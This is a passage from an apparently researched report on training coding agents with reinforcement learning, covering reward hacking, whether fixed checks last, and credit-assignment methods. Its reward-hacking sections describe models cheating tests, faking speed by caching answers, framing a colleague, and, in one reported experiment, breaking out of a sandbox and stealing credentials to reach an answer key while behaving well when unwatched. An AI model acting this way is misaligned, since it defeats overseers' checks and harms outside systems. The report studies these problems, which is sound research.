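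Whether a shortcut is bad also depends on the setting. A programmer who finds and uses a published fix has often done a good job. Looking up the fix is cheating in these tasks because the developers built them from problems that people had already solved, and a model that copies the answer learns little about solving the next problem. Nobody has published a fix for the subscription company's billing fault, so a model that had earned many of its rewards by finding published fixes would be much less useful there than you would expect from its benchmark scores.

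### Whether a fixed check can last

Others besides the Qwen team argue that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that when developers fix one form of cheating, another tends to appear in something they weren't measuring, and that the cause is structural. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic writes that monitoring models and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance.

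In one sense the claim is almost certainly true, because the model stops learning from the check once every attempt at every task passes. This does no harm, and developers can then write harder tasks.

The stronger claim is that continued training against a fixed check eventually makes the model worse. In the Qwen team's unmonitored run, for example, honest performance fell while the model kept collecting rewards. Chan and colleagues' legal model, which learned to fool its judge, is another example. But in both runs the model could find a gap in the check quite easily, so we can't infer from these runs what would happen with a well-protected check.

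In Li and colleagues' audit, the judge agreed with people on 90% of patches from the layered-reward run, which had trained against that judge for nearly 400 steps. It agreed with them on 89% of patches from the run that had never trained against it. If the model had been learning to exploit the judge, agreement should have been clearly lower for the layered-reward run. The judge probably stayed reliable because it compared each patch with a known correct repair, which gave the model less room to persuade it than an open question about quality would have. The audit is a modest-scale counterexample to Karpathy's expectation that a judge of this kind would last 10 or 20 steps.

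The Qwen team also cites Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves in a given way. This rules out an automatic checker that is always right about all code, but a developer only needs one that works for the code they are working on. The program verifiers in Ma and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the theorem because they sometimes fail to find a proof, but anything they do prove is true of the code.

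The claim is probably best read as a warning that checks need upkeep. A check becomes unreliable sooner if it leaves more unexamined or if the model trains harder against it. Zeng and colleagues planned for this by trying to cheat their own tests before releasing them. One of their trial submissions stored earlier answers and reused them, which made the code appear 194 times faster, while the legitimate reference solution was 38 times faster. They then changed the inputs on every timed run. A company that rewards speed, as Bansal's database experiment did, would need similar precautions and would have to revisit them whenever it trained a better model.

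### Misconduct beyond the tests

Reward hacking might matter more to a business if its effects extend beyond training. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on its coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of these models learned to cheat once they knew about the available shortcuts, but wider misconduct was inconsistent. One small model was willing to frame a colleague in 65% of trials, while another showed almost no change compared with a copy trained on tasks without the shortcuts. Whether cheating leads to wider misconduct seems to depend on the model and the details of training.

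*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at Anthropic. The researchers trained a large model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulated security exercises, the model later broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, it had never attacked systems without permission. It behaved well when there was no sign of a grader. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for this tendency to pursue whatever the grader rewards. The experiment compares the model before and after a great deal of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of cheating as cleanly as Golechha and colleagues' controls do.

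Developers don't yet have a dependable way to allow cheating without letting it spread. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested training on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and found that this training gave no protection. The risk to the subscription company is greatest if it adopts the business rewards that supporters propose, because an agent that knows its reward depends on the refund rate and can edit the billing system could alter the data used to calculate that reward.

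## Whether credit can be assigned across a long task

Even a tamper-proof reward is one number for a whole attempt. A coding agent may take 100 steps to earn it, and most of them may have little effect on the result.

Suppose an agent spends 100 steps on the billing issue. By step 11 it has opened the file that computes invoices. At step 12 it edits a shared function that rounds amounts of money, which breaks the invoices for annual plans. The remaining 88 steps are competent, including step 40, where the agent correctly counts the days a customer spent on each plan. But the validation tests cover annual plans, so the attempt fails. If three of the eight attempts in its group pass, GRPO gives every token in all 100 steps an advantage of −0.77. The update therefore makes both the bad edit and the correct day count less likely.

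Averaging over many attempts removes much of this unfairness, but the number of attempts needed depends on the length of the task.

### How noise grows with length

A simplified agent makes the relationship easy to calculate. At every step it chooses between two options with equal probability, independently of its other choices, and only the choice at step 12 affects the result. A single parameter controls how likely it is to choose the first option at every step. Let s be +1 when the agent chooses the first option and −1 when it chooses the second. If it chooses the first option at step 12, the attempt passes and gets an advantage A of +1. Otherwise the attempt fails and gets −1. In a task of T steps, one attempt changes the parameter in proportion to:

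A × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)

A always equals s₁₂, so their product is always 1. This is the useful signal. Each of the other T − 1 products is +1 or −1 at random. They average zero over many attempts, but in any one attempt they add noise with a standard deviation of √(T − 1):

| Steps | Signal | Noise in one attempt | Attempts needed to reduce the noise to the size of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
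| 100 | 1 | 9.9 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 31.6 | 999 |

The last column follows because averaging over N attempts divides the noise by √N. Given the information that only step 12 mattered, the training system could ignore the other steps and get the right update from a single attempt. Noise from step 50 affects what the agent learns about step 12 only because the steps share the model's parameters.

The steps in a real task affect one another. An agent may notice at step 30 that it has broken the annual plans, and one good search can make the next twenty steps easier. Zhang gives a similar estimate for 100 turns in a survey of credit-assignment methods, but cautions that no single multiplier holds for every task. The survey also describes an experiment called RAGEN, in which agents that learned from one final score came to repeat the same safe actions.

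A direct way to find the mistake would be to restore the sandbox to its state just before step 12, have the agent do something else, and see how often it then passes. Zhang treats this kind of comparison as the strongest evidence of what a step contributed. But grading a single 100-step attempt with eight replays from each step would take about 40,000 steps, since each replay would have about 50 steps left to run on average. Making more attempts at the whole task is simpler.

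### Groups that teach nothing

More attempts also help with another effect of length. If an agent gets each step right 95.5% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it passes 63% of ten-step tasks but only 1% of 100-step tasks. GRPO learns from a group only if the group contains both a pass and a failure. For a pass rate p and a group of n independent attempts, the chance of that is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

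At a 1% pass rate, only 7.7% of groups of eight are useful, so developers would have to run about 13 groups, or 104 attempts, for each useful one. Larger groups are useful more often:

| Pass rate | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 32 | Useful groups of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% | 72.4% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that when training on final scores seems to fail on long tasks, much of the reason is that the model makes too few attempts at each task per update. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent writes and runs Python code to carry out a user's requests. An attempt could last up to 50 turns, and it earned a reward of 1 only if the final state passed every test. Each of the 90 updates used 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks,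 for a total of 259,200 attempts. The model's success rate on the standard test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%.

When Pu and colleagues used groups of eight, the trained model scored 16.4 points lower. Part of that drop may reflect less training, since this run made a quarter as many attempts. Updating the model twice on each batch lowered the score by 17.4 points. In that setup, the second update used attempts from a slightly older version of the model. A reward that arrived a month after the attempt would make this problem far worse.

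The same approach raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.3% to 47.9%. These results are good evidence that a final score can train an agent over dozens of steps, provided the agent can make a very large number of attempts. The subscription company can't test 259,200 different ways of billing its customers.

### Credit for tests and failed commands

Partial credit gets more information from a small group. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRPO*, gave a model up to four tries at a programming problem and rewarded each try for the individual tests it passed. Their method gives harder tests more weight:

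w = e^(−2ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the group's tries that pass the test. A test that 10% of tries pass has a weight of 0.82, and one that 90% pass has a weight of 0.17. Nine easy tests together would still outweigh one hard test, by 1.49 to 0.82. The method therefore divides each weight by roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, which reduces the total weight of the nine easy tests to 0.17. The model's advantage for each try combines this partial credit with the result of the whole attempt.

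With ordinary GRPO, 60% to 70% of groups provided no training signal, while with VeRPO the share stayed below 25% and fell as training continued. Across six benchmarks, the model trained with VeRPO scored an average of 3.13 points higher than with GRPO. The largest gain was 8.83 points, on problems from the programming contest site Codeforces.

How tests are weighted affects how well partial credit works. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the unweighted share of tests passed, the model did worse than with GRPO on two of five benchmarks and better on three. The same reward lowered Pu and colleagues' score by 1.8 points, but a difference that small in a single pair of runs could be chance. Partial credit seems to help most when groups are small and hard tests are rare among easy ones.

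VeRPO wouldn't find the bad edit at step 12, though. Each of its four attempts is a complete program that the training system can test, but a repository task involves dozens of searches, edits and commands between testable versions.

*Group Verification-based Policy Optimization for Interactive Coding Agents* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces GVPO, a training method that keeps the reward for the final result but corrects the advantage of any step that causes a syntax error or crashes the program. On AppWorld's harder test tasks, an agent trained with GVPO beat one based on OpenAI's o1 by 12.7% and the best earlier reinforcement-learning agent of its size by 3.7%.

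Pu and colleagues' smaller agent, trained without any signal for individual steps, later scored 67.6% on those tasks, compared with 49.4% for GVPO. The corrections were therefore not necessary for a good result. They may still have helped, since the smaller agent's higher score could come from the newer model it started from.

Failed commands are also an unreliable sign of a bad step in debugging. Programmers often crash a program on purpose to reproduce a fault, and penalising every crash would discourage this. The bad edit at step 12 causes no crash, because the rounding function still returns a number.

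### Milestones

Running the project's tests at the time would reveal that edit. During training, *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) copies each edit into a second sandbox and runs the tests there while the agent continues working in the first. Waiting for the last results adds about two seconds to an attempt in which the model spends more than five minutes writing.

Their method measures progress with a potential, a number that depends only on the state the attempt has reached. For repairs to existing code it is:

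Φ = 0.05 × N + 0.2 × V

N is the share of relevant files that the agent has found. A file counts as 0.2 when its name appears in search results and as 1 when the agent reads its contents. V starts from the share of originally failing tests that now pass, and it is reduced by a penalty if the agent has broken any test that used to pass. The penalty is 0.1 plus half the share of originally passing tests that now fail.

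The method credits each step with the change in Φ that it causes. It also credits the step with a fifth of each later change, reduced by a further 10% for every step in between, because an edit often depends on an earlier search. It adds this credit to an advantage for the whole attempt, which is the attempt's result minus the average result of the other attempts in its group.

In the billing attempt, suppose that step 12 breaks a tenth of the tests that used to pass and that step 40 makes all the failing ones pass. Three of the other seven attempts succeed, so the advantage for the whole attempt is −0.43:

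| Step | Without milestones | With milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 11: opens the only file that needs changing | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| 12: breaks the annual plans | −0.43 | −0.46 |
| 40: counts the days correctly | −0.43 | −0.23 |

The correction to any one step is small, and the agent still gets a penalty for its good work. But the corrections are consistently in the right direction across attempts, so they add up while the random part of the advantage cancels out.

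Cui and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. The model solved 63.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 59.4% when they removed the milestones and kept everything else. On SWE-bench Pro, it scored 39.3% with the milestones and 34.7% without them. The agent also averaged 82 turns on SWE-bench Verified instead of 116. Removing the test milestones hurt performance more than removing the file milestones.

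These comparisons isolate the effect of milestones well, although Cui and colleagues reported the best of several checkpoints for each method, which can inflate the scores. Milestones also don't solve the problem of empty groups. For repairs, the training system sets aside any group whose attempts all pass or all fail and tries the task again later. Like Li and colleagues' layered reward, the method depends on a known fix and the tests it should pass.

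### When a bonus leaves the goal unchanged

Rewarding progress can change what an agent tries to achieve. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell describe an earlier experiment in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its destination. It was not penalized for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles.

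They proved that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if it has this form:

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount the task already applies to later rewards, and Φ can be any function of the state. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs and leave only the two ends:

total bonus = γᵀ × Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

Every attempt at a task starts from the same state. If Φ is also zero in every final state, every attempt earns the same total bonus, so the bonus doesn't change which policy has the highest expected reward. Riding in a circle earns nothing extra, because the agent loses on the way out whatever it gains on the way back. A bonus of any other form changes the best policy in at least some environments.

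SWE-MILE uses the idea but doesn't meet the condition, because an attempt keeps its potential at the end. Suppose an agent's total reward were 1 for passing plus 0.2 times the share of failing tests it fixed. A policy that passes half the time and fixes no tests when it fails would average 0.60. One that passes 45% of the time and fixes three quarters of the tests when it fails would average 0.62. Training would therefore favour the policy that passes less often.

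The method also penalises some good work. A programmer who reorganises code may break a tenth of the tests and repair them ten steps later. With Ng and colleagues' bonus and no discount, the later gain would fully offset the loss. In SWE-MILE, the step that broke the tests loses 0.03 and gets back only about 0.002. Cui and colleagues found that their chosen weights improved results and that larger ones eventually made them worse, as we would expect if the bonus starts to conflict with the real goal.

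### Comparing attempts that reach the same point

Another way to judge a step is to compare it with the steps other attempts took in the same situation. Suppose four of the eight billing attempts reach a point where the agent has opened the invoice file but changed nothing. Two then edit the shared rounding function and fail, while the other two edit only the billing function and pass. Comparing the four from that point isolates the bad edit without anyone needing to know the right fix.

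A method called GiGPO makes this comparison among steps that start from the same state. GraphGPO joins all the attempts into a map of states and credits a step for bringing the agent closer to a state that led to success. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, list results for both methods in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and Cui and colleagues tested them on software:

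| Method | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.3% | 58.2% |
| GiGPO | 94.3% | 58.4% |
| GraphGPO | 95.3% | 59.9% |

The difference probably comes from how often states repeat. Many attempts at a household chore pass through the same room with the same cupboard open, but two agents rarely produce identical repositories after 50 steps. Cui and colleagues therefore used a looser definition, in which two states match if the same numbers of tests pass and the agents have found and read the same relevant files. Under that definition, a billing patch that keeps the customer's discount can match one that loses it.

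The software column comes from researchers promoting a rival method, though they gave every method the same data and computing budget. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) also say in *ProCAP* that matching states become scarce in open-ended tasks.

### A hint at the point of error

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method that uses written hints to correct individual messages. Once the training system has picked out a message in which the model could have done better, it inserts a short hint just before that message. It then trains the model without the hint to move its token probabilities towards those it gives with the hint. TechTalks' *How Cursor's Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) identifies this as self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself.

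In Cursor's example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found" and continues. One bad call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. The hint is a reminder that lists the available tools. Suppose the hint lowers the probability of the nonexistent tool from 60% to 5% and raises that of a suitable one from 30% to 90%. The update then shifts the model's probabilities in the same direction for that turn only, while the reward for the whole attempt still applies to every turn. Cursor also used such hints for coding style and communication.

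In the compile-repair study, a related method did worse than the layered reward alone. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues applied their hints to every token of the attempt, whereas Cursor changes only the message with the mistake.

The hints also differed in content. Li and colleagues' hint was about the repair, which the agent is supposed to discover. A copy given this hint needs to investigate less, and a model that imitates it may stop investigating before it has found the repair. This fits one failure they saw, in which the model learned to stop early. Cursor's reminder lists tools that the agent can already use, so the model can learn to use them without the reminder.

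However, we don't know how much Cursor's hints helped. Cursor has not published a comparison of Composer 2.5 with and without them, and it also trained the model on harder tasks and on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. Li and colleagues measured their method's effect directly, so the evidence for the failure is stronger than the evidence that Cursor's hints worked.

Hints also require the step that went wrong to be found first, which is the hardest part of credit assignment. An error message shows where an agent called a nonexistent tool, but no message appears when the billing agent takes next month's price from the public price list. After an incident, an engineer could find that step and write the hint "Customers keep their discounts when they upgrade", but then the engineer would have done the credit assignment, and the training would only teach the model the result.

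### Whether the experiments are long enough

According to Zhang's survey of papers up to July 2026, researchers had evaluated credit-assignment methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, while agents working on real software issues routinely take 50 to 100 or more. Several of the experiments above also kept attempts short. VeRPO allows four turns, and Huo and colleagues limited attempts to 50 steps in ALFWorld and 30 in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

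Later work has largely closed the gap in turns. Cui and colleagues' training attempts averaged 47 turns when the agent repaired code, with a limit of 200. When it wrote a whole repository from a description, they averaged 112 turns, with a limit of 500. On NL2Repo-Bench, one benchmark for that task, the model trained with milestones scored 33.1, compared with 28.0 for the model trained with GRPO.

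A business outcome can arrive long after the agent finishes its task. Those repository attempts took about half an hour each, and Zeng and colleagues gave agents two to four hours for a single request in a chain, but the first wrong invoice goes out about a month after the billing patch. Nobody has shown that step-level credit works when most of the delay comes after the agent has stopped acting.

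The gains may also be unreliable. Zhang checked 42 papers in detail and found that only ten reported repeating their training runs. Many gains are a few points, so a second run could produce a different ranking.

An agent's tools and time limits can also affect its score more than the training method does. Pu and colleagues and Cui and colleagues started from the same 9-billion-parameter model. Pu and colleagues gave it only a command line and a limit of 80 turns, and it scored 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified after training. Cui and colleagues gave it more tools, 200 turns and a much longer working memory, and it scored 53.6% before any of this training.

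Zhang notes that no paper has systematically compared using a fixed amount of computing for more attempts with using it to assign credit better across fewer attempts. Zhang guesses that better credit assignment becomes worth the extra computing as tasks get longer. Cui and colleagues' results support this guess, but Pu and colleagues succeeded with final scores, which suggests that the tasks may have to be quite long, or each attempt may have to use a lot of computing.

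### Step scores as targets

A score for a step is a proxy too, and a model can learn to raise it without getting closer to a working program. SWE-MILE gives credit for each relevant file only once, which removes the incentive to open the same file repeatedly. But an agent could still get full credit by opening every file in the repository, since there is no penalty for opening irrelevant ones. This doesn't seem to have happened, since the credit is small and Cui and colleagues' agent took fewer turns after training.

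Adding up step scores can also hide a mistake. If 99 steps score 0.9 and the bad edit scores 0.1, the total is 89.2 out of 100. Zhang describes a method, PURE, that values a state by the lowest score among the steps still to come. That would be 0.1 here, and a model can't raise it by adding harmless steps.

Zhong and colleagues apply a similar principle, using a language model to label each turn separately for progress, use of what the agent has already learned, and compliance with the request. In one example, the agent must remove a song from every playlist. It deletes the song from one playlist but misses another that it has already seen. The turn gets 0.5 for progress and −0.6 for ignoring known information, which sum to −0.1. A serious violation of the request caps the turn's credit at −0.9, however much progress the turn makes.

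Averaged across three benchmarks, ProCAP beat GRPO by 4.1 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 9.9 points with a 9-billion-parameter one. It beat the best rival method that scores steps by 5.9 and 5.4 points respectively. With the smaller model, every rival step-scoring method therefore did worse than plain GRPO, so poor step scores can be worse than none. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training against a learned judge of code collapsed after about 190 updates, while training on test results remained stable.

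Even an honest judge with a complete transcript may not be able to tell whether a step helped. Zhang proves this with a small example. An agent takes one action when a hidden condition holds and another when it doesn't, and always succeeds. The transcript is the same whether the choice of action was essential or made no difference, because nobody saw what the other action would have done. A company that deploys one patch has the same problem, because it doesn't see what would have happened otherwise.

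*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, warns that the scores for individual steps used to train agents may rest on the same assumptions about progress as those used to evaluate them. If both count reading the relevant files as progress, an agent that reads more of them will score higher on both, whether or not its code gets better. Measuring the final result separately, as Cui and colleagues did with benchmark tests, avoids this problem but brings back the weaknesses of the tests.

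Precise credit can even make those weaknesses worse. In two of the three passing billing attempts, the same edit makes the failing tests pass and drops the customer's discount. A milestone method would give that edit more credit than any other step, so the model would probably learn the mistake sooner than with GRPO.

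## Whether reinforcement learning produces hierarchical reasoning

Credit would also be easier to assign if the agent made fewer decisions. When one choice in 100 settled the simplified agent's result, it took 99 attempts to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Suppose the agent instead chose ten plans in a row, each determining its next ten steps. If one of those ten choices settled the result, nine attempts would be enough.

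On the billing issue, one such plan might be to find out what the customer pays now before setting a new price. The searches, edits and test runs would follow from that plan. If the reward arrived a month later, training would then have to assign credit among a handful of plans instead of hundreds of commands. So it matters to a business whether reinforcement learning teaches hierarchical reasoning, in which a model chooses a strategy and then carries it out in smaller steps.

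In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning does produce hierarchical reasoning. They trained language models on mathematics problems and vision models on problems with images, and tracked how the wording of the solutions changed.

### Finding the planning words

Wang and colleagues divide a solution into planning tokens, which steer the strategy (e.g. "Let's try a different approach"), and execution tokens, which are everything else (e.g. "so we add 5 to both sides").

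To find planning tokens automatically, the researchers collect every phrase of three to five words from a large set of correct solutions. Software converts each phrase into numbers that represent its meaning and groups phrases with similar meanings. The researchers then count how many solutions contain any of the phrases in each group. They keep the 20% of groups with the highest counts, because a phrase that appears in solutions to many different problems is probably about how to solve problems in general. Every token in a phrase from these groups counts as a planning token.

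They then follow several measures during training. Perplexity shows how surprising the model finds a piece of text. If it gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Semantic entropy measures the variety of planning phrases:

H = −Σ f log₂ f

Here f is one phrase's share of all planning phrases used. If a model uses four phrases equally often, H is 2 bits. If one phrase makes up 85% of the total and the other three 5% each, H is 0.85 bits. A fourth measure, conditional entropy, shows how varied the execution steps are after a given planning phrase.

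### Reliable steps, then more varied strategies

Early in training, the perplexity of execution tokens falls steeply and then levels off. Wang and colleagues explain that one arithmetic error can ruin a solution, so the reward first favours reliable calculation. Later, the semantic entropy of the planning phrases keeps rising, while the variety of the steps that follow them stays about the same. Solutions become longer and more accurate over the same period. The researchers conclude that once a model can calculate reliably, it improves mainly by exploring strategies.

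The pattern varies between models. Several that began with good basic skills, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct and both vision models, went almost straight to the second phase. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B became more reliable at execution but never moved on to exploring strategies, and its accuracy stalled and eventually fell. This fits the claim that strategy drives lasting improvement, but also shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to the second phase.

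Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o read failed solutions and choose the main cause of each. Planning errors fell more than other errors in every model. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the other errors didn't fall at all, which counts against a theory in which execution improves first. The researchers suggest that better execution didn't lead to more correct answers while the strategy was still wrong. That is plausible, since GPT-4o could name only one cause per failure, and a solution may still fail on arithmetic after its plan improves.

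Most of this evidence is correlational. Semantic entropy, solution length and accuracy rise together, but longer solutions have room for more kinds of phrases regardless of what made accuracy improve. A model that had only learned to check its arithmetic more often would also write "let me verify" more often.

Extra length can be waste, at least in coding agents. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less Tokens*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on software tasks. GRPO raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 32.8% to 37.4%, but the tokens it read and wrote per task rose from 4.5 million to 6.8 million. Their method, HERO, starts to reward brevity on a task once more than 60% of the attempts at it succeed. The model trained with HERO scored 40.0% with 4.5 million tokens per task. The word "hierarchical" in HERO's full name refers to ranking success above saving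 tokens, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents learn to plan.

### Extra credit for planning

If strategy is the bottleneck, GRPO wastes effort by giving every token in an attempt the same advantage. Wang and colleagues therefore propose Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment, or HICRA, which changes the advantage A of each planning token:

A′ = A + 0.2 × |A|

Execution tokens keep their original advantage. For planning tokens, an advantage of +1 becomes +1.2 and an advantage of −1 becomes −0.8, so they are reinforced more when an attempt succeeds and penalized less when it fails.

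HICRA's effect seems somewhat different from the researchers' description of it as concentrating the training on strategy. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so when three of eight billing attempts pass, a pass gets an advantage of +0.625 and a failure gets −0.375. HICRA changes these to +0.75 and −0.30 for planning tokens, so the gap between a plan that worked and one that failed barely changes, from 1.00 to 1.05. The gap stays the same at a pass rate of one half and shrinks at higher pass rates.

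HICRA changes the total much more. In GRPO the eight advantages add up to zero, so a phrase that appears once in every attempt gets no overall push. With HICRA they add up to 3 × 0.75 − 5 × 0.30, or +0.75, so the phrase becomes more likely even though it made no difference to the result. HICRA is therefore largely a bonus for using phrases on the list. That might still help, because training has more strategies to select from when the model considers more of them. But the bonus itself may account for part of the higher semantic entropy that Wang and colleagues point to in models trained with HICRA.

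The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six sets of math problems. AIME is a competition for American school students. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a training recipe that other researchers had already published.

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Minerva | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GRPO | 68.5 | 60.0 | 96.2 | 88.5 | 50.0 | 72.7 |
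| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, HICRA | 73.1 | 65.1 | 97.2 | 90.2 | 50.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO | 24.9 | 23.8 | 83.0 | 51.2 | 38.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, HICRA | 31.0 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 54.0 | 42.5 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, GRPO | 16.3 | 11.4 | 77.6 | 46.7 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 18.8 | 14.8 | 80.2 | 52.4 | 39.7 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, HICRA | 18.8 | 14.8 | 80.2 | 55.1 | 38.6 | 45.9 |
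| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO | 8.9 | 0.5 | 53.0 | 25.0 | 27.2 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HICRA | 8.3 | 0.8 | 54.8 | 27.1 | 25.8 | 21.2 |

HICRA beat GRPO on 11 of the 12 comparisons with the two Qwen3 models, but the gains are fairly small in absolute terms. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the rise from 68.5% to 73.1% is fewer than one and a half extra problems. Wang and colleagues averaged 32 attempts per problem, which removes most of the random variation between attempts, but they don't show how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

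On Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which doesn't treat planning tokens differently, had scores identical to HICRA's on four of the six sets and higher on a fifth. On Llama, HICRA scored higher on four sets and lower on two, with no clear advantage. The researchers think a model that can't reliably carry out its plans gains little from making more of them.

A comparison with a more general bonus supports HICRA better. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to be less certain about all its tokens. Token entropy rose, but the model scored only 57.4% on MATH-500. Encouraging variety everywhere was clearly worse than encouraging it in selected phrases. To show that the phrases matter because they express plans, the researchers would also need to test the same bonus on an equal number of other tokens, and they don't report such a test.

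### Whether the phrases are plans

The published list of planning phrases may not capture planning well. It includes single words such as "but", "so", "now" and "since", although the procedure is supposed to collect phrases of three to five words. "So" can introduce a new strategy, but more often it introduces the next line of algebra. Wang and colleagues say a strategic phrase should appear in many solutions but only sparingly within each one, yet their procedure selects only for phrases that appear in many solutions.

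The semantic entropy curve kept the same shape when 30% of the phrases were removed from the list at random. This shows that the results don't depend on particular phrases, but the same could be true of a list of common linking words.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, went beyond correlation by changing individual tokens in solutions. They used GRPO to train a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the models in the HICRA experiments. Then they had the original model generate solutions to 120 AIME problems. At each step, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens and used the trained copy's token if they differed.

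This changed about 4% of the tokens. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained copy's 19.3%. A few decisions therefore produced most of the benefit of training, as the hierarchical account predicts.

Most of those decisions didn't look like planning phrases, however. Zhang and colleagues examined 9,099 substitutions in successful solutions to problems that the original model had always failed. About 75% were ordinary content words, while only 2.6% were openings and signs of reflection such as "Alright" and "Wait". The trained copy wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per solution and the original only 0.3 times, but when the researchers forced the original to write it at places chosen by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%.

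HICRA lets the model decide where to use the phrases instead of inserting them by rule, and it rewards successful attempts more than failed ones. But the result is still a reason for caution about any method that rewards the wording of a plan, because the benefit seems to come from noticing when something needs checking.

Ordinary words can also express a plan, as in "count the overlap first", so the 2.6% doesn't measure how much planning there was. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) found that planning words were unusually common where a reasoning model took over from a weaker one. That analysis included only words that matched its list of planning keywords or its arithmetic patterns. This excluded most of the ordinary words that dominated the substitutions Zhang and colleagues counted, so both findings could be correct.

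Plans are even harder to find in a coding agent's work. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) used fixed rules to sort 13,620 turns by coding agents into phases such as retrieval, diagnosis and planning. Planning accounted for at most 0.1% of the generated tokens. According to the study, this doesn't mean the agents failed to plan, because its rules assigned any turn that mixed planning with a tool call to another phase. An agent's decision to open the discount code before the invoice code is part of a plan, but a list of phrases would miss it if it appears only as a command to open a file.

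There appears to be no published test of HICRA on a coding agent, so its usefulness for such agents is unknown. Wang and colleagues name code generation and tool use as future work. Zhang's survey calls the distinction between planning and routine steps highly relevant to agents but cites no test on agents.

### More phrases, fewer approaches

If training makes a model's strategies more varied, its attempts at the same problem should differ more from one another. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, found that they usually differ less. They collected 256 attempts per problem from models that other developers had trained, and grouped attempts whose text overlapped heavily. Some models had learned by reinforcement, some by imitating a stronger model's solutions, and some by imitation followed by reinforcement. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems,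 the average number of groups per problem was:

| Training | Groups of correct attempts | Groups of incorrect attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.6 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Imitation | 48.9 | 8.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 26.6 | 3.5 |

The number of incorrect groups fell partly because a more accurate model makes fewer incorrect attempts, so there were fewer to group. The fall in correct groups is more informative, because a more accurate model makes more correct attempts, yet these formed about a quarter as many groups.

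The pattern on mathematics problems was similar but weaker. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning reduced the number of correct groups for a small base model from 4.4 to 3.3. When reinforcement learning followed imitation, the number stayed about the same, going from 22.2 to 22.5.

Matsutani and colleagues also sorted sentences by meaning and mapped which kinds followed which. After reinforcement learning, a few kinds accounted for a much larger share of the connections. These might be the plans in a hierarchy, but the researchers didn't label them by function.

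This finding can be consistent with the rise in semantic entropy, which measures the variety of planning phrases rather than the variety of approaches. Suppose eight attempts are evenly split among four approaches, and each attempt contains one planning phrase that names its approach. Semantic entropy is 2 bits. If all eight attempts use the same approach after training and contain the same five planning phrases, semantic entropy rises to log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. A model can therefore write longer and more elaborate plans while considering fewer alternatives.

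For an agent learning from outcomes, the number of alternatives it tries matters more. If all eight billing attempts take the new price from the public price list, the model cannot learn from their rewards that another approach is better.

The code result warrants caution because the base model and its reinforcement-trained version were both built for mathematics, and the four models differed in training data as well as method. Grouping by overlapping text can also separate two programs that use the same plan but different variable names.

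### Bringing out a skill or creating one

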